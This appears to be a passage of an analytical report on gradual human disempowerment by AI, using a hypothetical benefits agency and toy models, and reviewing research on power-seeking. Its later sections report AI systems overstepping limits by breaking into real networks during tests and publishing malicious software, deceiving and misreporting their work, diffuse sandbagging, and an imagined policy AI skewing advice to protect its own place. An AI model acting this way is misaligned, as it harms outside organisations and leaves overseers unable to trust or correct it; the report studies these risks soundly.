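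In 2026 adoption was further along than resistance, at least in public services such as the American unemployment offices that already used AI to process claims. Jedlička lists several forms of opposition, including hunger strikes, union bargaining, and attempts to sabotage AI companies by "poisoning" their training data. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but expects them to grow, partly because the people now at risk include skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Surveys also show that the public is divided over how AI will affect jobs and whether to trust it.

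Professionals may organise better, but the same skills make them expensive, which gives employers more reason to replace them. Much of this opposition targets AI companies or particular employers. It shows, as Jedlička says, that people are not passive, but it is weak evidence that anyone would fight to keep human officials in a benefits agency. An analyst should therefore treat resistance as likely in general but estimate it separately for each institution, paying particular attention to whether people resist before or after the institution stops needing them.

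### AI systems as resources, structure or agents

The list of groups at the agency contains only people and their organisations. Whether AI systems belong on it depends on what makes something an agent. Newman explains that in Archer's theory, people have agency because their ability to reflect on their situation gives them relative freedom. Archer's later work considers whether an AI system could have the same ability.

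Archer argues that an AI system could in principle be a person. A person needs a body of some kind, though not necessarily a human one, as well as a first-person perspective, the ability to reflect, and concerns, meaning things that matter enough to act on. Archer considers three objections:

- **AI systems cannot tell right from wrong.** Archer replies that societies increasingly run on regulations, which people obey to avoid a fine and not out of conviction, so the lack of a moral sense excludes AI systems less than it once would have.
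- **AI systems have no emotions.** People can care about something without emotion, as when they keep spare light bulbs. They can also feel strongly and do nothing, like many of those who wept at a photograph of a dead child on an Aegean beach but gave asylum seekers no help.
- **AI systems are not conscious.** Archer thinks that self-awareness works through an inner conversation, in which people ask themselves a question, hear their own answer and rephrase it. A system that can both speak and listen could do this too.

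The reply about consciousness is the most important and the least secure. Archer wrote before chatbots became common, as Carrigan notes in *CfP*, a call for papers on this work. Many current AI systems write out their reasoning and correct it before they answer, which looks rather like Archer's inner conversation. But Archer sets aside the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine could handle language correctly without understanding it. That argument applies equally to language a machine addresses to itself.

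Archer illustrates the theory with an imaginary medical researcher, Homer, and an AI assistant, Ali. When their study of a tumour needs a kind of analysis Ali cannot do, Ali compares the available software and later rewrites some of its own programs. Ali does not care about the patients, but it wants to help Homer solve the problem, and its "employment" depends on doing so. An AI system like Ali in the agency's policy unit would have what Archer calls a vested interest, because it would lose its place if a minister brought back the human economists.

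Morgan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asks how people would come to treat AI systems, whatever the systems really are. British principles for robotics, which came out of a 2010 expert meeting, treat robots as tools and require that somebody always be responsible for them. Morgan considers this sensible for existing technology but too narrow, because people respond to what they believe about a machine. If an AI adviser gives opinions and things turn out well, people may begin to rely on its preferences, and it becomes a social agent "with voice" even if nobody knows whether it has a mind. Morgan also imagines an AI system that asks to become a legal person because it has calculated that it could serve people best by taking decision-makers to court.

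For the benefits agency, the choice between these views changes what the model can explain.

| AI systems enter the model as | Who gains the influence that others lose | Why the disability test stays the same | What the analyst may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Whoever controls them | The finance ministry and the supplier use them to defend their interests | Costs that remain even when nobody wants them |
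| Part of the structure | Possibly nobody | Every minister inherits the same software, budgets and missing expertise | Advice that changes what ministers want |
| Agents with interests | Partly the AI systems | The system in the policy unit benefits from the present arrangement | Human interests that would explain the same result |

If a model treats AI systems only as resources, any influence that some people lose goes to other people. Such a model can show power moving from officials to managers or suppliers, but it cannot show people as a whole losing influence. A model that treats AI systems as part of the structure can show this, because a structure can block everyone's influence. If the model treats AI systems as agents with their own interests, it is no longer purely structural, because those interests are part of the explanation.

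The simplest solution is to let the place of AI systems in the model change over time. In the first cycle, they are resources that the managers buy and use against the backlog and the union. By T4 the agency and other departments cannot do without them, so in the second cycle they are part of the structure that the new minister inherits. This matches Morgan's view that power lies in social systems, not in the technology.

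An analyst should list an AI system as an agent only if there is evidence that it pursues something its operator did not ask for. Obedience alone does not settle whether a system is an agent, because a soldier who obeys every order is still an agent who could have refused. But if a system always does what the managers intend, giving it a separate row would count the managers' interests twice. The analyst should still record the system's advice. If three ministers in a row give up on reform because of the policy system's estimates, the analyst should note that their goals changed, and when, even if every estimate was honest.

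AI systems without interests can also change an institution the way Archer's primary agents do, by all doing the same thing. Suppose an agency's disability rules require a claimant to be unable to walk "a reasonable distance". Two thousand officials would read that phrase in many different ways, so a claimant who lost in one town might win in another. But two thousand copies of one AI system would probably all settle on much the same distance. The agency would then have a new rule, even though no minister had chosen it and the AI systems had no interest in creating it.

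## Calculating whether influence falls, settles or recovers

In the structural elaboration stage, an analyst compares T4 with T1. The benefits agency's dependence on people fell from 96 to 6 per cent between those dates. That comparison alone cannot show whether people's influence will keep falling, settle or recover, because they enter the next cycle with less influence over how much more the agency automates. To find out, the analyst has to repeat the cycle many times, which is easiest with a few equations.

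### A small model of repeated cycles

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. It follows dependence, D, and the strength of people's formal rights, F. Both start at 1. Human influence, P, is their average:

P = (D + F)/2

In each cycle, D and F change as follows:

D becomes D[1 − a(1 − sP)]

F becomes F − k(F − D)

- **a** is the speed of replacement: the share of the remaining human work that AI systems would take over in one cycle if nobody restrained them.
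- **s** is how far influence restrains replacement. If s is 0, influence makes no difference. If s is 1, people with full influence can prevent replacement entirely.
- **k** is how fast rights follow dependence: the share of the gap between F and D that closes in each cycle.

Suppose a = 0.3, s = 0.8 and k = 0.2. In the first cycle P is 1, so people's influence cuts the speed of replacement from 30 per cent to 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 6 per cent, and D falls to 0.94. F stays at 1 because there is no gap between it and D yet. In the second cycle D falls by 6.7 per cent and F falls to 0.99. By the tenth, D is falling by 17 per cent a cycle because people have less influence to slow it. After ten cycles D is 0.31, F is 0.62 and P is 0.46, and all three are falling towards zero.

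Judging people's position by their rights understates their loss along the way. After five cycles, rights (F) have fallen by only a tenth, to 0.90, while dependence has already fallen by a third.

| Version of the model | Influence after ten cycles | Influence in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, s = 0.8, k = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Replacement at half the speed (a = 0.15) | 0.73 | 0 |
| Rights never weaken (k = 0) | 0.68 | 0.5 |
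| Weak resistance (b = 1) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Strong resistance (b = 2) | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Resistance that needs influence (b = 2) | 0.59 | 0 |

Halving the speed of replacement only delays the decline. Influence reaches 0.46 after about seventeen cycles instead of ten, and keeps falling towards zero. If rights never weaken, influence cannot fall below 0.5, however little institutions need people.

The last three rows add resistance, since people may fight harder as they lose more. They multiply a by 1 − b(1 − P), where b is the strength of resistance. Replacement stops when this factor reaches zero, at P = 1 − 1/b. With b = 2, influence settles at 0.5. If b is 1 or less, the factor stays positive as long as people have any influence left, so influence falls to zero.

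With b = 2, influence dips slightly below 0.5 before it settles. The factor turns negative during the dip, so people win back some of the work. If they could stop replacement but not reverse it, influence would settle at 0.47.

This form of resistance assumes that people resist most strongly when they have least influence. Since they may need influence in order to resist, the last row uses the factor 1 − bP(1 − P) instead. Resistance is now weak at first, when people have little to complain about, and weakens again as they lose the influence they need to resist. With b = 2, resistance can at most halve the speed of replacement, and influence falls to zero. Stopping the decline requires a b of more than 4. With b = 5, influence settles at about 0.72, but if a shock pushed both D and F below about 0.28, resistance would be too weak to stop influence from falling to zero.

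After ten cycles, the two versions with b = 2 give influence of 0.62 and 0.59. Anyone measuring influence then would struggle to tell whether it would settle at half or fall to zero.

### What the model assumes

Most of these results follow directly from the assumptions. Without resistance, D cannot rise in the first equation, so its fall to zero is built in. The model leaves out new kinds of human work, although earlier technologies created many of them. It also doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, which could be one budget year or a decade of contracts.

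The floor is 0.5 because the model averages D and F, which makes rights count for half of influence even when nobody needs the people who hold them. That weight is generous, because the right to strike gives workers little influence over an employer who can do without them. If the model multiplied D and F instead, influence would fall to zero even if rights never weakened.

The weakest assumption is that k is above zero. Britain and the United States ended conscription without taking the vote from the men they no longer needed as soldiers, as one would expect if k were zero or very small. The model can therefore show only what must be true for people to keep some influence, not that they will lose it. Either rights must be worth something on their own and outlast dependence, or resistance must grow quickly enough to stop replacement while people can still resist.

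### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skill instead of influence. Their main equation is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − G) − βHG

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and G is the share of tasks they hand to AI. Park and colleagues call this share D, but here D stands for dependence. In the first term, people learn from the tasks they keep, and learn faster if they already have some skill. In the second term, they forget how to do the tasks they hand over. The small number ε lets people learn even if they have lost all their skill. In a second equation, people hand over more tasks when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others are doing the same.

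In simulations of 100 people, skill stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80, where K = 1 would mean that AI matches a human expert. Skill then falls steeply, to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold near K = 0.85. Better AI therefore leaves people much less capable, which is the paradox in the paper's title. Calculators don't have this effect because they take over only a narrow range of tasks.

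The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI system with K above 0.8 outperforms them from the first step, and the threshold's position may partly reflect that choice. In the equations without random variation, the skilled state stays stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, so if the hypothesis is right, heavy users of AI should be losing skill rapidly.

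Park and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps some tasks free of AI. With K at 0.9, reserving 20 per cent of tasks raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability. That is correct as a relative increase but easy to misread, because people still end up with less than a third of full skill. Reserving 40 per cent raises final skill to 0.53. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, since people have to practise whenever it fails.

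Their claim about irreversibility is weaker than it looks, because recovery in their model is slow but possible. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that people who had lost all their skill would take about 2,000 time steps to regain half of it, even without AI. Solving their equation with their own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. This is close to the 78 steps they report in a separate test of recovery.

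### The colonoscopy study

Park and colleagues estimated one of their rates of forgetting from a study of doctors performing colonoscopies. They summarise the result as a 21 per cent decline in detection "when the AI is removed", although nobody removed the AI in that study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to spot growths in late 2021. Once they had the AI, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent after.

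The difference remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they acknowledge that other changes could explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres then performed nearly twice as many examinations as before, so both the patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the centres had AI. Either lost skill or a different mix of patients might explain that.

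Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients in the first phase and 30.0 per cent in the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling in Poland may have been temporary. Their measure is cruder, because the doctors judged polyp size by eye. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase.

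*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One study is a weak basis for a model of civilisation-wide dependence. Doctors who still perform colonoscopies every week are also in a very different position from an agency that has dismissed its officials. The agency lacks the skill because the people who had it have left, whether or not they have forgotten anything.

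### Wages and institutional capacity

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting what AI systems earn as labour income too. Human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work:

w = w₀e^(−λL)

L is AI's share of labour, w₀ is the starting wage and λ sets how fast wages fall. This curve does not follow from an earlier model of production, though Stiefenhofer presents it as if it does. In that model, output is the product of capital, human labour and AI labour, each raised to a power, and more AI labour raises human wages. The wage also depends on the number of human workers raised to a negative power, so it grows without limit as that number approaches zero. Stiefenhofer concludes instead that it falls to zero.

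The measure of power also works badly if AI wages approach zero, as Stiefenhofer expects. People would then receive nearly all labour income, and so appear to hold nearly all the power, until the last of them stopped working and their measured power fell to zero at once. The model also ignores votes and ownership. Its equations give no independent reason to expect wages to collapse, though that may well happen.

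Sahoo (2026) models a case closer to the benefits agency in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that governments spend on visible crises and neglect slow problems, so they gradually lose the experts who could challenge an AI system's recommendations. In the model, an institution loses 8 per cent of its capacity a year if it delegates every decision, and another 9 per cent if it leaves that capacity unused. Together these rates would leave about 6 per cent of the original capacity after fifteen years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years.

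An analyst could not use this model as it stands. Sahoo specifies only that delegation increases as capacity is lost, and no term allows capacity to recover, so the loss is irreversible by assumption. The historical evidence is also unreliable. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5 per cent.

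However, Sahoo identifies a plausible obstacle to recovery. An institution that wants its experts back has to pay for them every year, and they compete for that money with whatever crisis is in the news and with AI systems that keep getting better. A manager at the benefits agency who asked for money to train officials in rules the AI systems already apply correctly would probably lose out to one who asked for money to stop a surge in fraud.

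### How change spreads between the economy, the state and culture

These models treat one institution or skill at a time, or lump everything together. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people who lost influence over the economy, for example, could use the state to get it back.

First, the links between economy, state and culture can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Second, fixing a problem in culture, like fixing one in the economy, can shift the burden to another system. A government that protected citizens from manipulative AI-made culture would gain great power over what they read and believe. If voters responded by taking more control of the government, any beliefs they had absorbed from that culture would have more influence over it. Third, the same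 incentives to use AI act on all three systems at once, so none of them can be relied on to repair the others.

In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the post's author asked why the three systems, which start in good order, would not keep each other that way. If people kept their wealth, they could pay for the culture they want and keep control of the state. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the systems are tightly linked but thought they could just as easily make each other worse.

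The small model can show both effects. Suppose AI replaces people faster in the economy (a = 0.3) than in the state (a = 0.1), and the restraint on replacement in each depends on people's average influence over both. After twenty cycles, influence over the economy is 0.12, compared with 0.08 if the two were separate, and influence over the state is 0.47, compared with 0.57. Linking the two therefore raises people's influence over the economy by 0.04 but lowers their influence over the state by 0.10. This result depends on the averaging, which allows neither system to overrule the other. A parliament that could forbid companies to replace people would protect human influence better, for as long as it was willing to use that power.

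The same post proposes a way to keep the burden from falling permanently on the state. The government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and legally bar them from spending more than the returns. People would then have their own income without a new decision to pay them each year. Kulveit replied that investors still need the state to enforce their property rights. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. The proposal would spread ownership widely, but it would also leave everyone dependent on income they couldn't replace with a wage.

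Change can also spread between departments without lobbying or persuasion. Once the tax and housing departments had built AI systems around the benefits agency's assessments, anyone who wanted to change the disability test had to rebuild three systems instead of one.

### What makes a loss irreversible

A low P describes people's position at one date, but a permanent loss, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, also depends on whether they can still regain their influence. An analyst therefore has to estimate the resources needed to regain it and compare them with the resources of the people who want to do so. Lock-in can happen because the resources needed increase or because those people lose their money, votes or organisation.

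At the benefits agency, the cost of bringing back officials rises even if nobody defends the new system. At the earlier prices of £40,000 a year for an official and £35,000 for an AI system, bringing back an official costs an extra £5,000 a year. If the price of the AI system falls to £5,000, the extra cost is £35,000. The savings the finance ministry has already spent, the spending law and the other departments' software add to this cost.

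Lost expertise may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the AI systems could train new officials over about two years while continuing to pay claimants. A government could also repeal the spending law if it had enough votes in parliament.

Those votes are harder to find after automation, because the officials' union has gone and most claimants have little reason to campaign. The remaining supporters of reform are mainly people with unusual claims and the charity that represents them, and they would have to persuade a government to spend a lot of money on a service that appears to work.

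Sahoo describes another route to lock-in, in which people choose an AI system's goals at one moment and it keeps pursuing them as people's values change. An obedient AI system would accept new goals, so this can happen at the agency only because the rules themselves are hard to change. The disability test therefore keeps enforcing the priorities of the ministers who wrote it.

Reform could still become possible if the finance ministry found new money or a scandal united claimants. On this evidence, the agency is locked in for one minister and perhaps for several, which is far short of a permanent loss for humanity. That would require every institution capable of reversing the change to be in a similar position at the same time, with no country left outside as an example or a source of help.

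### Whether people could fix the problems as they appear

The same post argues that if the loss is slow, most of the work on the problem can wait. In its view, an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup has to be prevented in advance, because it may be too late to respond once it becomes visible. Gradual disempowerment, it argues, would give people years to study what was going wrong, and increasingly capable AI to help them fix it. If it threatened everyone's survival, everyone would also have an enormous incentive to stop it.

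This is a serious objection, since people in 2026 may well choose the wrong remedies for institutions that do not exist yet. The replies under the post are mostly about why people who see the problem might still not act. One of the paper's co-authors expects some leaders to accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could disagree about how to divide the gains.

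Another commenter doubted that truthful AI advisers would prevent such mistakes, because leaders regularly choose bad advisers today. The post's author thought advisers were more likely to give too little warning of a disappointing future than of a deadly one. That concession applies to the benefits agency, where nobody is in danger and the service keeps improving.

In the small model, influence keeps falling after a government stops replacing human work, so by the time people notice a loss, they are already committed to a larger one. If the government stops all replacement after five cycles, influence is 0.78 at that point but continues down to 0.67, because rights go on weakening until they match dependence. If it waits until the tenth cycle, influence is 0.46 when it acts and ends at 0.31. This further fall disappears if rights do not follow dependence, and it is smaller if governments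 can also restore human work.

The risk of waiting therefore depends on what the repair requires. A government can correct a bad rule in a week, and AI systems may help it to find a better one, but rehiring an experienced workforce or rebuilding an organised group that has broken up takes longer. For the benefits agency, waiting would have been fairly safe while a few hundred officials could still do the work by hand, but much riskier once the last of them had left.

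## Modelling the same loss as misbehaviour by AI systems

The structural model assumes that every AI system at the benefits agency obeys its operators. Supporters of the agent-centric model think this assumes away the main danger. If AI systems reliably did what people asked, they would say, a minister who had lost influence could ask for help in getting it back, as Shulman suggested. They fear AI systems that give dishonest help or resist correction. Their model explains a loss of influence in four steps:

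1. Developers build a capable AI system that acquires a goal they did not intend.
2. The system can achieve that goal better if it has more power, or if nobody corrects it.
3. It gets an opportunity to gain power or avoid correction.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

All four have to happen, so people can prevent the loss by breaking the chain anywhere.

### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at work such as science or business strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to be true by 2070 if the earlier ones were true.

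| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% |
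| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith called the original figure highly unstable, and it is sensitive to changes in the estimates. Raising only the two 40 per cent estimates to 60 per cent would more than double the total, to about 12 per cent. Those two premises concern how hard it is to align AI systems and whether people could contain the ones that go wrong.

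The argument depends on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts an AI system that seeks power with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. At the benefits agency, a badly written rule stays bad until somebody rewrites it, but an AI system that would lose something from the change might work against the person making it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a recent version of the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, with two explanations of how unintended goals arise. Developers may reward the wrong thing, and a capable system may then pursue the reward even if it understands what they wanted. They may also reward the right behaviour without knowing why the system behaves that way. For example, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether a trainee official is polite to claimants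 out of kindness or because the supervisor is listening. The problem is worse with AI systems because they can often recognise a test.

In this version, a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile to people. A benefits system whose only goal was to keep its recorded errors low would meet that goal more easily if nobody could reopen its decisions, and claimants would suffer as a side effect.

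Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that advanced AI systems may not have goals that conflict with ours, and that some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is right. They reply that such a system might know what is right and do something else. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Since then, AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory.

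### Claude's break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which its Claude systems broke into real organisations' computers. In each case, testers had asked Claude to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of data. They told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The incidents occurred across seven test runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

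In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

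The researchers also reran the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 decided to publish the package. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before. The only change that stopped it from publishing the package as planned in every run was a flat statement that it was dealing with the public internet.

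The other systems behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** realised that it had found a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in 69 per cent of reruns, 23 per cent when the researchers added a notice forbidding access, and none when an operator forbade it directly.
- **An unnamed research system** stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It did so within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from that point. But when the researchers gave it explicit permission to abandon an impossible task, it always did so soon after its original target had shut down.
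- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but a fault in the test prevented it.

Anthropic concluded that the systems had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination with other AI systems or attempts to conceal what they had done. The incidents therefore support only part of the agent-centric chain. Mythos 5 gathered accounts and passwords because they were useful, which is consistent with the agent-centric model of a capable system, but it did so in pursuit of the goal its testers had set. It also asked eight times to stop, which a system that wanted power for itself would be unlikely to do.

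Mythos 5's beliefs are harder to establish. When researchers interrupted it to ask about real-world harm, it said harm was possible in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when they described the answer as private. Tools for reading its internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it had not written down. Anthropic treats this evidence as suggestive at best.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a single problem with suppliers rather than four failures by AI systems, because one outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic took a similar view at first, but after its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

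A later experiment suggests that the configuration error is only part of the explanation. Anthropic put eight Claude systems through a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. They all faced the same kind of temptation, so the differences must come largely from the systems. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, in the harmful runs, the systems correctly believed that their surroundings were at least partly fake.

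Mythos 5 also misbehaved when nobody had made a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 such actions in the institute's tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19. Anthropic's finding that Claude hid nothing covers only the company's own four incidents, so it does not rule out deception in the institute's tests.

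In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of that attack. None of the eight Claude systems it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. Nobody had trained it to attack anyone, so this is fairly direct evidence that flawed rewards can teach a system more than its developers intend.

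### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to offer the system in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, and expected it to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that Astra did worse than the previous version in two evaluations, on staying within its authority and on reporting what it had done.

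Misreporting is more relevant to the benefits agency than the break-ins are, because ministers depend on AI systems' accounts of their own work. But these results don't show why Astra misreported. It may have learned in training that people reward work that looks finished, in which case it wasn't deceiving people to gain power. Comparing Astra with an earlier version also doesn't show how often either of them deceived anyone.

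Under the agent-centric model, the case is a warning because OpenAI had built a system that deceived people more than its predecessor did, and a success because OpenAI found this in testing before the public could use the system.

### How misbehaviour could cause a slow loss

Misbehaving AI systems could also cause a slow loss of human control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put power-seeking under misalignment, where an AI system causes the harm itself. They put gradual disempowerment under systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". They warn that the categories overlap, and they do when power-seeking leads to a gradual loss of control. Carlsmith's argument requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor one dominant system, because the power-seeking of many systems could add up.

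An analyst can apply the agent-centric model to the benefits agency by changing only the assumption that its policy system is honest. Suppose the supplier trained that system on ministers' ratings of its advice. Ministers gave low ratings to advice that the agency's economists later contradicted, so the system learned to favour whatever kept it from being contradicted. It would be contradicted less often without the economists, so when managers ask whether the policy unit still needs them, it answers no. The minister likes the saving, and nobody asks for a second opinion.

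Once the economists have gone, the system overstates the cost of any reform that outside experts would have to help design. Loosening the disability test is one such reform, so the new minister receives an inflated estimate and gives up. The minister sees what they would have seen in the structural version. Over ten years, four or five ministers might give up in the same way without the system ever disobeying an instruction.

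Auditors could find such a bias by averaging the errors of many estimates. Suppose that honest cost estimates typically miss by 20 per cent in either direction and that the system adds 10 per cent to its estimates for reforms it would rather avoid. One inflated estimate would look like an ordinary mistake, but the average error of 16 estimates would be reliable to within about 5 percentage points, so the bias would begin to show. However, auditors learn the true cost only of reforms that go ahead, and the inflated estimates mean that fewer do.

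Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's case that its AI systems are safe enough to use, treats "diffuse sandbagging" separately from other threats. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and diffuse sandbagging would spread small shortfalls across many tasks. An AI system that did this in a policy unit might never cause an incident that anyone could investigate.

Self-serving advice from AI systems could also speed up a decline that has structural causes. In the small model of repeated cycles, s measures how far people's influence restrains the replacement of human work. If AI systems persuaded people to restrain it less, and s fell from 0.8 to 0.6, people's influence after ten cycles would be 0.30 instead of 0.46. An analyst who saw only the faster decline could not tell whether bad advice or a tighter budget had caused it.

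There is much less evidence for this slow route than for reckless behaviour. The Claude incidents lasted hours, and Anthropic found no purpose in them beyond the exercise. Astra's misreporting is closer to this route, but self-serving advice would also require a system to favour the same outcome across thousands of separate conversations. An AI system could do this without a long-term plan if training had given every copy the same bias.

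### An illustrative calculation of takeover risk

The agent-centric model is easiest to quantify when misbehaviour ends in a takeover, in which AI systems seize power and people lose all their influence at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that in any one cycle there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has an unintended goal. If it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that it seeks power. If it seeks power, there is a 50 per cent chance that it gets an opportunity, and if it gets one, a 20 per cent chance that nobody stops it. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of takeover per cycle.

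If p is the chance of takeover in each cycle, the chance of at least one takeover in n cycles is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2 per cent, the risk is 18 per cent over ten cycles and passes 50 per cent after 35. If alignment is perfect, no system ever acquires an unintended goal, so p is zero and the risk stays at zero however many cycles pass. This result follows from the assumptions, because the calculation includes no way for people to lose influence except through a system acquiring an unintended goal. The structural model's decline also follows from its assumptions.

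In the structural model, influence falls a little in every cycle, whereas in the misbehaviour model it stays at 1 until a takeover and then drops to 0. Average influence across possible outcomes is 0.82 after ten cycles, but in each outcome people have either all of their influence or none. Those who still have it might see no sign in their own position that a takeover was coming.

The weakest assumption is that p stays the same. If AI systems became more capable faster than developers learned to align them, and p grew by a fifth each cycle, the risk over ten cycles would be about 42 per cent. If developers learned from each failure and halved p each cycle, it would be about 4 per cent. The cycles may also not be independent. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, ten cycles without incident could mean that the method works or that no AI system has yet had a good enough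 opportunity to misbehave.

### What the agent-centric model does well

The model's main advantage is that people can examine the cause it proposes. Anthropic could return to the moment when Mythos 5 made its decision, change one sentence, and rerun the decision many times, which nobody can do with a finance ministry. If a policy system distorts its estimates, investigators can give it pairs of reforms that differ only in whether they threaten the system's place, and compare the answers.

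AI developers can also act on what they find. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back certain larger training runs for longer while it raised its safety requirements. It introduced an alignment evaluation that new systems must pass before its own staff use them. Anthropic found that extra alignment training lowered the median score on a measure of biased reasoning from about 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale. A few companies make the most capable AI systems, so a change at one of them can affect thousands of institutions at once. The benefits agency's minister, by contrast, would have to persuade a finance ministry, a parliament and two other departments.

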